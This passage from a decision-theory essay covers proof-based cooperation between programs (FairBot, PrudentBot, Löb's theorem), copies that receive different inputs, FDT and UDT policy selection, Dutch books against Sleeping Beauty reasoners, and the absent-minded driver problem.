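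J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get $1,000,000. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most $1,000, so the two copies form a program equilibrium. But Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one program makes both defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

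In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot and look for one that cooperates with a wider range of programs. Having each program simulate the other doesn't work, because each would simulate the other simulating it, without end. Their FairBot instead cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If the axioms are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

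It is not obvious what two FairBots do, since each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates with it. Barasz and colleagues treat them as two separate programs, so the argument does not rely on their being copies. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B has a proof, A is true.
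2. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
4. Peano arithmetic can prove line 3, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

Each FairBot then has its proof, so both cooperate. Here, both players get the million because of the same theorem that led the agent to take the $5. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the derivation for a FairBot facing itself, as part of an argument that the pair is an equilibrium.

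If neither FairBot found a proof, both would defect, which seems just as consistent. Barasz and colleagues explain that the FairBots cooperate because each needs a proof in order to cooperate. To check this, suppose a program instead cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects. Replacing "cooperates" with "defects" in the four lines proves that two such programs both defect, even though their rule sounds more trusting. So two exact copies can be certain to match and still get the worse outcome, depending on which proof their code searches for.

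FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different axioms, as long as their proof systems have enough in common to support the argument. In *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev (writing as Cousin it) describes a variant in which each program looks for a proof that both programs' outputs are the same and cooperates if it finds one. These programs can also differ in their code and proof systems. The statement they prove is similar to line 1 of the twins' proof, but it follows from Löb's theorem instead of from shared code.

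FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it can easily prove that the program will cooperate. It thereby gives up $1,000 that it could have gained by defecting, since the other program's choice doesn't depend on FairBot's. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, using slightly stronger axioms, that the other program would defect against one that always defects.

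| | Exact copy | Same rule, different code | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **PrudentBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

To get these results, PrudentBot has to check how the other program would treat a third program, as well as how it treats PrudentBot. The extra check lets it tell whether the other program's cooperation is conditional. Barasz and colleagues prove that any program of this general type that checks only how the other program treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, must also cooperate with a program that always cooperates.

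No program does best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Being able to predict the other player can even be a handicap. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a person and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person expects the agent to predict her choice, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, so she gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

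### Limited proofs and different inputs

Real programs can't search through every proof. Barasz and colleagues describe a FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length *N*, and say that it still cooperates with itself if *N* is large enough. Slepnev's variant also uses limits. His argument follows Löb's proof but tracks the length of each step, since a proof that a sentence has a proof is somewhat longer than the original. Critch proved a general version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and processing speed. A later post, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, replaces the theorem with programs that openly include a mechanism others can use to get them to cooperate, and extends the idea to three players.

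Barasz and colleagues don't conclude that intelligent, rational players will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They consider the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial and say that even the limited searches might take impossibly long.

A causal decision theorist can also submit a FairBot without changing her views, because the other program reads her submission and so her choice affects what it does. Twins in separate rooms have no such influence on each other. But a program in one room can prove the same things if it already has the other's code, and a copy that knows it is a copy can get that code by reading its own. The FairBots' proof therefore works for the twins too, though a causal decision theorist needn't accept it as a reason to cooperate.

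If the twins' inputs label them "player one" and "player two", A and C are the outputs of one program on two inputs, and the agent can't prove line 1 just by noting that the code is the same. It also has to examine what the program does with the label. Two FairBots that ignore their labels still cooperate, because their proof uses only the rule each follows. But if the shared program reads the label and treats player two differently, the agent may be able to prove that its copy runs the same code but not that they choose alike.

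## Copies that observe different things

A label is only one way for copies to receive different inputs. If an agent and her copy both run the procedure *f*, the agent on input *x* and the copy on input *y*, then the agent does *f*(*x*) and the copy does *f*(*y*). When *x* and *y* differ, determinism alone doesn't guarantee that the two acts are the same, so all four cells of the payoff table can occur again.

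The two acts still come from one procedure, though, and it may treat different inputs in related ways. A calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048 and also for 1048 + 6288, because addition ignores the order of the numbers. More generally, suppose that *f* first reduces its input to the features it uses, *h*(*x*), and then picks an act from those features:

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*))

If *h*(*x*) = *h*(*y*), the copies must choose alike even though they see different things.

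The dependence is total if an agent who hasn't yet worked out what *f* returns could deduce her copy's act from her own, whatever she does. It is partial if she could infer something about her copy's act from her own but not always deduce it, and absent if she could infer nothing. Total dependence doesn't require the copies to do the same thing. If a rule always made them do opposite things, she could still deduce her copy's act from her own.

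### Wallpaper, labels and stakes

Three versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma show how much depends on *f*. In the first, the copies' rooms have different wallpaper. In the second, someone tells one copy that she is "left" and the other that she is "right". In the third, only one copy learns that the stakes have changed.

| What differs | Total if | Partial if | Absent if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wallpaper** | *f* never uses it | *f* uses it only to settle close decisions | *f* scrambles its whole input to pick an act |
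| **Label** | *f* treats the labels alike, or always oppositely | The agent thinks *f* probably treats them alike | *f* has an unrelated rule for each label |
| **Stakes** | *f* ignores them | *f* cooperates up to some bonus and defects above it | *f* has an unrelated rule for each bonus |

Suppose the agent's wallpaper is blue and her copy's is green. If *f* uses only the rules and the payoffs, the color has no effect and the copies act the same way. The agent may be able to confirm this by reading her code. But *f* can also depend on details that are irrelevant to the game. A program might turn its entire input into one long number, scramble it, and cooperate if a particular digit of the result is even. Knowing what it does in the blue room would then not help predict what it does in the green one.

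Less contrived programs can have a similar weakness. A commenter under *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* points out that an agent's observations can make some acts much easier to find by proof. A proof-based agent in the green room might therefore find a different proof first and act differently.

As before, with the usual payoffs, the agent should cooperate as long as *q*, her confidence that her copy's act varies with hers, is above 0.001.

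Labels differ from wallpaper because a sensible procedure may use them. In the game with two doors, where the copies win only by choosing different ones, the rule "take the door that matches your label" wins $1,000 for each copy without the risk of relying on a coin flip. (Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, makes a similar point with numbered copies.) The copies' choices are still fully dependent, even though they take different doors.

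In the prisoner's dilemma, both players have the same payoffs, so exchanging the labels doesn't change the game. A procedure that respects this symmetry returns the same act for both labels, but a deterministic procedure need not respect it. If "left" defects and "right" cooperates, the copies average only $500,500, though the left copy gets its best possible result.

An agent can also be wrong about how a label changes the other player's choice. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes a program playing Chicken against another instance of itself. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each would like to go straight while the other swerves, but the worst result is for both to go straight. The instance playing as player one evaluates a policy by supposing that player two will observe it and respond. It expects player two to swerve if it goes straight, so it goes straight. Player two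 reasons the same way about player one, so both go straight and crash, although each expected the other to swerve.

Suppose both copies read the usual rules, and then the agent alone learns that her bonus for defecting has risen from $1,000 to $600,000. If her copy's act is sure to match hers, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $600,000. If its act is independent, she gains $600,000 by defecting. She should now cooperate only if *q* is above 0.6, so the doubt that hardly mattered with the smaller bonus can now change what she should do.

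If the procedure ignored the stakes, the copies' choices would remain fully dependent. But it would also cooperate when the bonus was $2,000,000, where defecting is better whatever the copy does. A more sensible procedure cooperates when the bonus is below some cut-off and defects when it is above. If such a procedure cooperates for $600,000, it also cooperates for $1,000. If it defects for $600,000, the cut-off could be anywhere below that, so a copy offered $1,000 might cooperate or defect.

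Let *r* be the probability that the copy cooperates if the agent defects. Defecting is worth $600,000 + *r* × $1,000,000 by the evidential calculation, so she should defect if *r* is above 0.4. She probably should, because the usual bonus is so small that her copy would still cooperate under most cut-offs.

The copy may suspect that the agent has heard the news. Let *n* be the probability it assigns to her having the news and defecting. Otherwise, it expects her to make the same choice it does. Cooperating is then worth (1 − *n*) × $1,000,000 to the copy and defecting is worth $1,000, so it cooperates unless it is more than 99.9% sure that she has the news and will defect.

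### One variable for each observation

FDT's equation has a separate variable for each possible observation. The agent's graph, not the equation, determines whether setting one of these variables changes the others.

Yudkowsky and Soares work through a case with two such variables, a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts a million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the thousand. The agent sees that both are full. She sets the variable for what her function returns on seeing "full" and leaves the one for "empty" as it was, with some probability *q* that she would take both boxes. The predictor is right 99% of the time, so the two hypotheticals are

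- One-box on seeing "full": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*
- Two-box on seeing "full": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*

She takes one box whatever *q* is. She would also take one box if the "empty" variable changed with the "full" one, since one-boxing on both is worth $990,000 and two-boxing on both is worth $11,000. The example therefore doesn't test whether she should hold the other variable fixed.

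The difference in wallpaper separates the copies, because there is one variable for the blue room and another for the green room. If nothing in the agent's graph connects them, setting the blue variable doesn't change her copy's act. She then uses the causal calculation and defects, and so does her copy. The difference in wallpaper therefore costs each of them $999,000. The variable's label also includes the agent's beliefs and her graph, so a difference in either would separate the copies in the same way.

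Pearl's operator cuts the arrows that lead into the variable it sets. If the two variables are linked only by a common parent, representing whatever *f* does with the features it uses, then setting the output for the blue room doesn't change the output for the green room. For the agent's choice to affect her copy's output, she would have to draw an arrow from her own variable to her copy's, treat the two as a single variable, or intervene on the parent. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, and that this matters in some problems with several agents.

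*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) makes the missing link between copies an explicit part of the decision problem. Ordinarily, an agent's policy for an observation determines only what she does when she makes that observation. The paper adds a "dependence function", which takes her policy for every observation and determines how it affects the acts in each place. For example, the function could specify that her copy does in a green room whatever she would do in a blue one. Someone still has to supply the function, just as someone has to supply FDT's graph.

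### May the other output stay fixed?

Schwarz's question about how far a supposition should spread applies to these copies. When an agent supposes that her function returned a different act in one problem, may she hold fixed its output in another?

If she always may, the wallpaper copies defect, because choosing in a blue room and choosing in a green room are different problems.

If she is never allowed to, she can choose an act in one problem because it helps her in another, like the agent who defected against her copy because she also expected to play 1,000 strangers.

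A sensible theory must allow the agent to hold the other output fixed in the strangers case but not in the wallpaper case. One way to distinguish the cases is to look at the reasoning that leads to each act. Suppose the agent argues, "My wallpaper is blue and my copy's is green. We have different inputs, so I may hold its choice fixed, and so I should defect." If we swap "blue" and "green", the argument is as good as before, so her copy reaches the same conclusion. Both defect because each has reasoned in the same way that their choices are separate. The same thing happens if she argues from her label.

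Such an exchange doesn't work for the strangers, because "I am playing my copy, so I should cooperate" is no reason to cooperate with a stranger. It doesn't work for the changed stakes either, because the other copy can't use the argument "My bonus is $600,000, so I should defect."

This test applies to procedures that reason, but not to one that scrambles its input. It also gives no clear result when the arguments are similar but the numbers differ, as with the cut-off.

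### A sure loss in colored rooms

Evidential reasoners who treat a choice as evidence about choices made after different observations can accept bets, one by one, that together guarantee a loss. Conitzer (2015) constructs such a set of bets, called a Dutch book, in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*.

He starts from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after making her forget the Monday awakening. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer one half, because she knew she would wake whichever way it landed. "Thirders" answer one third, because over many repetitions only a third of her awakenings follow heads. Beauty on Monday and Beauty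 on Tuesday resemble two copies, since they run the same procedure and neither knows what the other does.

Christopher Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty can pay 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. At each awakening, she can pay 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. Both bets look fair to a causal halfer. If she buys every bet, she loses 15 and wins 10 on heads, and she wins 15 and loses 10 twice on tails, so she loses 5 either way. An evidential halfer avoids this loss by declining the second bet. She assumes that if she buys it now, she also buys it at any other awakening, so it gains 10 on heads but loses 20 on tails.

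Rachael Briggs proved that this holds more generally. Let Cr(W) be a halfer's confidence in a possible world W, *N*(W) the number of times Beauty wakes in it, and *X*(W) what a bet gains there each time. An evidential halfer accepts the bet if

Σ Cr(W) · *N*(W) · *X*(W) > 0

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds. The factor *N*(W) is there because she supposes that she accepts the bet every time she wakes. A causal thirder uses the same formula for a different reason: she counts each bet once but gives more probability to worlds in which she wakes more often. Briggs showed that anyone who bets this way is safe from Dutch books. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers along similar lines, arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem.

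Briggs assumed that Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. In Conitzer's variant, she always wakes on both days, still without remembering Monday on Tuesday, but the rooms have different colors. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite color to Monday's. The bookie offers two bets:

- **Bet 1**, on Sunday, costs 20 and returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey.
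- **Bet 2**, whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, costs 24 and returns 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite color to Monday's.

The four possible results are equally likely, and a Beauty who accepts every bet loses 2 in each of them.

| Monday | Tuesday | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black | White | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
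| Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

An evidential Beauty accepts them all:

1. On Sunday, she thinks a grey room is 50% likely. Bet 1 returns 21 on average and costs 20, so she takes it.
2. She wakes in, say, a white room. This rules out the last row. The other three rows each contain one awakening in a white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each now has a probability of one third.
3. The black room would present her with the same bet and an exactly symmetrical situation. She therefore takes her choice in the white room as strong evidence of what she does in the black one.
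4. If she accepts, there is a two-thirds chance that she wins 9 twice and a one-third chance that she loses 24 once. On average she gains (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4, so she accepts.
5. If she wakes in a black room, the same reasoning leads her to accept there.

A causal Beauty declines bet 2 because she counts only the current bet, which costs 24 and returns (2/3) × 33 = 22 on average.

Before the experiment, the evidential Beauty could have seen that always accepting bet 2 loses 3 on average, since it gains 18 half the time and loses 24 the other half. Her calculation in the white room goes wrong because she has ruled out the row in which Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey. She therefore counts what she could win by accepting in a black room but not what she could lose.

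An FDT agent doesn't rule out that row, because she uses her observation only to choose which variable to set. If she links the white and black variables, accepting is worth −3. If she leaves them separate, her white-room bet is worth (−24 + 9 + 9 + 0)/4 = −1.5. She declines the bet either way. The loss therefore comes from letting choices vary together across observations while also ruling out possibilities based on one of those observations.

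### Is the evidence really there?

An evidential theorist could avoid the loss by refusing step 3, as some formal work does by definition. An information set is a group of decision points that a player can't tell apart. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), an evidential player who considers a different act supposes that she does it at every point in her current information set and nowhere else. Under this rule, Beauty in the white room treats her choice as unrelated to what she does in the black room, so she declines the bet.

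Conitzer thinks such a rule is unreasonable. He imagines that Beauty has had her brain examined. If the examination showed that separate parts of her brain make decisions in white rooms and in black rooms, she might fairly treat the two decisions as unrelated. But if it showed that color has no influence on the part that decides, it would be very odd for her to ignore that. Conitzer's objection requires only one case in which she has good evidence that color has no influence.

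He also thinks the evidence is good by default. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a reason the side should matter. Conitzer notes that Beauty doesn't need to be certain that her choices match, and that the bets still work if she is 99% confident. They work whenever 12 times her probability of a match exceeds 8, which means any probability above two thirds is enough.

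Memory loss isn't essential either. Conitzer replaces the two awakenings with two psychological twins, White and Black, who share a bank account and can't communicate. Only White wakes with probability 1/4, only Black with probability 1/4, and both with probability 1/2. A twin who wakes assigns probability 2/3 to the other being awake and assumes that the other would choose as she does. By the same arithmetic, both accept, and their account loses 2 whatever happens. Conitzer admits that the twins are less clearly irrational, since rational players can do badly together in a prisoner's dilemma. But White and Black, unlike those players, want the same thing.

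Schwarz has argued that some losses of this kind should be blamed on a player's partner, not on the player. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, he discusses a game in which causal reasoners paired with each other lose $5 while evidential pairs gain $5 on average. A causal player with a causal partner, he notes, would have expected to lose $15 if she had chosen differently. White doesn't have this excuse. Given that Black accepts, White's bet is worth (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2, so she would have done better to decline. Evidential theorists will object that this calculation holds Black's choice fixed, which they refuse to do.

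Causal reasoners are not always safe from such bets. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a sure loss for causal thirders in another version of Sleeping Beauty. Hitchcock's bets guarantee a loss for causal halfers, so the paper presents the two results together as an argument against CDT. It attributes the loss to CDT letting outcomes that the agent knows are impossible influence her decision. Defenders of cooperation make the same objection about the off-diagonal cells. Some defenders of EDT don't accept that a Dutch book is decisive, and *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues for this position. Conitzer's best reply is that Beauty would still lose even if she knew the bookie's whole plan in advance and he knew no more than she did each time he offered a bet.

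Caspar Oesterheld argued that the best plan an agent could make in advance always passes an evidential halfer's test. He then added that his argument considered only dependence between decisions that follow the same observation, and that Conitzer's case shows the argument fails when symmetric decisions are also treated as dependent. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) reports the same obstacle in a game where always playing "left" pays 2 on average and always playing "right" pays 4/3, yet an evidential halfer plays "right" at both of her information sets.

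As a remedy, Oesterheld proposes that an agent identify with everything in the world that is perfectly correlated with her. In Conitzer's example, Beauty would then count the white and black awakenings together when she works out where she might be. Each of the four rows contains at least one of them, so a halfer would assign probability ½ to Tuesday's room being grey. Accepting bet 2 would have an expected value of ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3, so she would decline.

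Conitzer considers a similar way of grouping the awakenings, but objects that it is hard to justify leaving out the grey awakening without mentioning the bets, which shouldn't affect what Beauty believes about the coins. Oesterheld's rule leaves it out because Beauty has no bet to decide in the grey room, but this makes her beliefs depend on her choices in the way Conitzer finds hard to accept. The rule also requires a perfect correlation between her choices, so it doesn't apply to a Beauty who is 99% sure that they match, and she still takes the bets.

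### Acting only on what both copies have seen

Vladimir Nesov, who devised the rule of doing whatever one has proved one won't do, imagines sending a perfect simulation of your mind away on a spaceship. As long as neither of you observes anything from outside, you both run the same computation, so your decisions determine what happens on the ship, however far away it is. You would still choose alike if you both learned the same thing at the same moment. For example, someone could send the ship a report of what happened on Earth a year ago and show you the same report when the simulation reads it.

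But suppose you have also seen this morning's news, which hasn't reached the ship. According to Nesov, you can't use the news, or any conclusion you draw from it, to control what happens on the ship. That is why this kind of control doesn't let anyone send a message faster than light.

Your input to *f* has a shared part *s* and a private part *u*. The simulation's input has the same shared part but a different private part *v*, so you do *f*(*s*, *u*) and it does *f*(*s*, *v*). These actions are sure to match if *f* ignores the private part. A copy could therefore keep the dependence total by ignoring whatever the other copy hasn't seen.

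Copies can do better by ignoring private information even when it looks valuable. Suppose both know that one of them has a $600,000 bonus for defecting and will be told so, while the other has a $1,000 bonus and will be told nothing. If they act on everything they know, the one with the news defects. The other hears nothing, infers that her partner has the news, and defects too, so they get $600,000 and $1,000. If both use only the information they share, each treats herself as equally likely to have either bonus. Cooperating then gets her $1,000,000 and defecting gets her an average of $300,500, so both cooperate. The copy with the news gets $400,000 more than if both had acted on everything they knew.

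She would do even better, though, if she used the news while her partner ignored hers, because she would defect against a cooperator and get $1,600,000. If she calculates what the news is worth before deciding whether to ignore it, she may well decide to use it, and her partner has no matching calculation to perform. Her procedure therefore has to discard the news before she calculates its value. Neither CDT nor EDT includes this step, since both require an agent to use everything she has observed.

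A copy also shouldn't ignore all private information. If a warning light comes on in the spaceship, the simulation should deal with the engine even though nobody on Earth can see the light. It needs a rule for which observations to use, but if it bases that rule on what it alone has seen, the copy on Earth may choose a different rule. Each copy also has to know what the other has seen. If you can't tell whether last year's report reached the ship, you don't know whether the report belongs to *s* or to *u*.

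## Choosing a policy instead of an act

Two copies can agree on how to use their observations even if they have seen different things. Each sets aside everything she has observed and asks which policy would do best according to the beliefs she held beforehand. She then does what that policy prescribes for her actual observations. Because both copies run the same deterministic search from the same earlier beliefs, they must choose the same policy, even if their acts differ. Neither needs to know what the other has seen, as long as those beliefs give each possibility a probability.

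The simulation on the spaceship can still respond to its warning light, because "if the light comes on, deal with the engine" is part of any good policy. The copies who might hear about a $600,000 bonus have four policies to compare. Before the news arrives, each copy is equally likely to receive it.

| On hearing the news | On hearing nothing | Copy with the news gets | Other copy gets | Average |
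|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Defect | Cooperate | $1,600,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Cooperate | Defect | $0 | $1,001,000 | $500,500 |
| Defect | Defect | $600,000 | $1,000 | $300,500 |

Both copies cooperate. If the bonus had been above $1,000,000, the policy in the second row would have had the highest average, and only the copy with the news would have defected.

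Soares and Fallenstein call this method policy selection. They point out that an agent who uses it can always imitate one who acts on everything she has seen, since doing so is itself a policy, but that the second agent can't always imitate the first.

### Two numbered copies

Wei Dai found that his first version of UDT lacked this step. He imagined two copies of an agent, one given the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise. This is the earlier two-door game with numbers as labels.

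In Dai's first version, an agent who receives an input looks for the best output *for that input*, by working out what would follow logically from each output she might give. He had assumed that a good policy would result if every copy did this. Write S(1) for what the shared program returns on reading "1" and S(2) for what it returns on reading "2". Copy 1 needs to know what S(1) = A implies about S(2), and Dai argues that neither possible answer helps her:

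- Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. The copies then always match, and they get nothing.
- Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both options now look worth $10, so copy 1 is indifferent and may as well choose A. But copy 2 goes through the same reasoning and also chooses A, so again they get nothing.

The second case is more surprising because each copy correctly thinks that they win by choosing differently from each other. Either option seems to bring about the win, so each copy has no reason to pick one over the other.

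Dai's repair, which he calls UDT1.1, has each copy put her number aside and compare complete policies:

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | A | A | $0 |
| S₂ | B | B | $0 |
| S₃ | A | B | $10 |
| S₄ | B | A | $10 |

S₃ and S₄ tie for best. Both copies take S₃ because it comes earlier on the list, and then each looks up her own number. Copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and they win.

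Some readers found the problem trivial, since a sensible person would pair 1 with A and 2 with B. Dai replied that he knew the right answer too, but wanted to find out whether an agent could reach it by considering logical correlations alone. He concluded that the agent couldn't.

An agent who chooses a policy still needs those correlations. When copy 1 evaluates S₃, she supposes that copy 2 follows S₃ as well. An agent who follows updateless CDT supposes that the policy changes only in her own machine. If she thinks her copy is equally likely to choose A or B, whatever its number, all four policies are worth $5 to her, so she has no reason to prefer S₃.

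Soares and Fallenstein show the same gap with a case they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher has an AI agent's original source code and could release a virus that would cost her and the agent $150 million each, unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. After she gets the code, but before she decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it never pays. If the agent rewrites itself, so does the version she is studying, and she doesn't release the virus. But the agent's actions now have no causal effect on the code she already has. An agent using updateless CDT therefore treats her prediction as fixed, does not rewrite itself, and pays. To refuse, the agent has to choose a policy and also treat everything that computes its algorithm as changing with that choice.

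UDT1.1 also inherits the trouble with impossible suppositions, since the agent's program settles on only one policy.

### Breaking ties together

Comparing policies leaves the numbered copies with a tie between S₃ and S₄, so whether they win depends on how they break it. If each copy tossed her own coin to choose between the two policies, she would be equally likely to choose A or B. The copies would then differ half the time, no more often than copies who toss coins and have no numbers.

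Any rule for breaking the tie will do if both copies share it and it doesn't refer to their numbers. "Take the earlier policy on the list" works, but "take the policy on which *I* choose A" makes copy 1 take S₃ and copy 2 take S₄, so both choose A. The list rule can accidentally fail in the same way if the copies order their lists differently. Suppose copy 1's screen shows A above B, copy 2's shows B above A, and each lists the policies in the order of her own screen. Copy 1 then comes to S₃ first and copy 2 comes to S₄ first, so both choose A again. To avoid this, each copy has to treat her screen's layout as another private observation and build her list from a description of the game that both copies have.

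Dai says the repair is straightforward only when the agents have the same source code and the same preferences. Agents with different preferences may rank the policies differently, and agents with different code may break ties differently. He had hoped that separate agents, each accounting for logical correlations, would reach an outcome that was good and fair for all of them. The case of the numbered copies made him doubt this, because correlations weren't enough even for two agents who wanted the same thing.

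Without numbers, the copies can differ only by using private randomness. If each flips a coin that gives A with probability *p*, they differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half.

The advantage of having numbers grows with the number of players. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, where exactly one of twenty people must send a telegram, the chance of success if each sends with probability *p* is

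20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹

The chance of success is highest at *p* = 1/20, where it is 38%, the same as with rolling twenty-sided dice. Twenty numbered copies can do better by adopting the policy "send a telegram if your number is 1", which succeeds every time. They have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 policies to choose from, and exactly twenty succeed, one for each possible sender. To guarantee success, they must again break the tie together, by all choosing the same one of these twenty. If each copy picked one separately at random, she would have a one-in-twenty chance of sending a telegram, and the group's chance of success would fall back to 38%.

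Before she learns her number, a selfish copy should favor this policy. It gives her a one-in-twenty chance of a billion dollars, worth $50 million on average, compared with about $19 million if everyone rolls dice. If she then learns that she is number 7, she knows she will get nothing, but she still has no reason to abandon the policy, since sending a telegram would only stop number 1 from winning.

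### The absent-minded driver

Dai's copies need a policy because they observe different things. Game theorists had already compared policies with single acts in games of imperfect recall, where a player may forget what she has seen or done. The best-known example is Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's absent-minded driver. A driver comes to intersection X and, if she continues, to intersection Y. The intersections look the same to her, and at Y she doesn't remember having passed X. Leaving at X is worth 0, leaving at Y is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver at X and the driver at Y are like two copies with the same input, except that the second exists only if the first continues.

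If the driver always does the same thing, she gets 0 by exiting or 1 by continuing. She can do better with a source of randomness. If she continues with probability *p* at each intersection, her expected payoff is

V(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Suppose she plans this at home and then reconsiders when she reaches an intersection. Under the plan, she reaches X on every trip and Y on two thirds of trips. If she reasons as thirders do about Sleeping Beauty, and gives more probability to places she visits more often, she is at X with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 and at Y with probability 2/5. As a causal reasoner, she holds fixed what she does at the other intersection:

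- Exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing now is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

Neither act looks better than the other, so she has no reason to depart from her plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein's paper contains a general result of this kind, and Jessica Taylor later proved a version for any agent who acts only on her current observation. The driver's case shows why it holds. For any *p*, continuing looks better than exiting by (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*), and the numerator is the slope of V. If some act looked better than what the plan prescribes, she could raise V by doing it slightly more often, so the plan wouldn't be the best one.

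An evidential driver who is a halfer reaches the same plan by a different calculation. She divides the probability of each whole trip equally among the intersections on that trip, and she assumes that she uses the same *p* at both intersections. Her expected payoff, summed over the intersections, is then V(*p*), so she picks the best plan. Oesterheld's argument about evidential halfers extends this calculation to agents who make several different observations, though Conitzer's Dutch book limits that argument.

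The best plan therefore survives act-by-act reasoning, but bad plans can too. Suppose the payoffs are now 1 for leaving at X, 0 for leaving at Y and 2 for driving past both. Then V(*p*) = 1 − *p* + 2*p*², and the driver does best by always continuing, which gets her 2. If she instead plans to always exit, then when she reaches an intersection, she is sure it is X. If she continued, she would expect to exit at Y and get 0, so she exits and gets 1.

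The plan to continue with probability 1/4 passes the test too. She is then at X with probability 4/5, and both acts are worth 0.8 to her. Yet this plan is worth only 7/8, less than any other plan. V is flat there because it is at its minimum, and a driver who considers one intersection at a time can't tell a minimum from a maximum.

An evidential driver avoids both mistakes because she changes her behavior at the two intersections together. Linking only choices that follow the same observation lets her coordinate with herself at X and Y, but Dai's copies 1 and 2 can't coordinate this way because they read different numbers. Choosing a policy allows coordination in both cases.

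Taylor's result also applies to problems in which a predictor works by running a copy of the agent. The simulated choice then counts as one more intersection. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* studies generalizations of the argument that a causal reasoner should take one box if she may be in the predictor's simulation.

### A thousand dollars left behind

Neither the driver nor the numbered copies have to do anything that looks bad once they see where they are. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the best policy does require this. As before, the predictor is right 99% of the time and goes by what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full. The four policies are worth:

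| On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

These figures match Yudkowsky and Soares's, except that their paper misprints $10,010 as "$110,00". The best policy is to take only B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty.

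An agent who follows this policy and finds B full sees $1,001,000 and takes only $1,000,000. Under both CDT and EDT, she would take everything, because she can see the million and nothing she does will make it disappear. EDT gives the same result as CDT here because her act is no longer evidence about the contents of a box she can see into. However, agents who would take everything hardly ever find B full.

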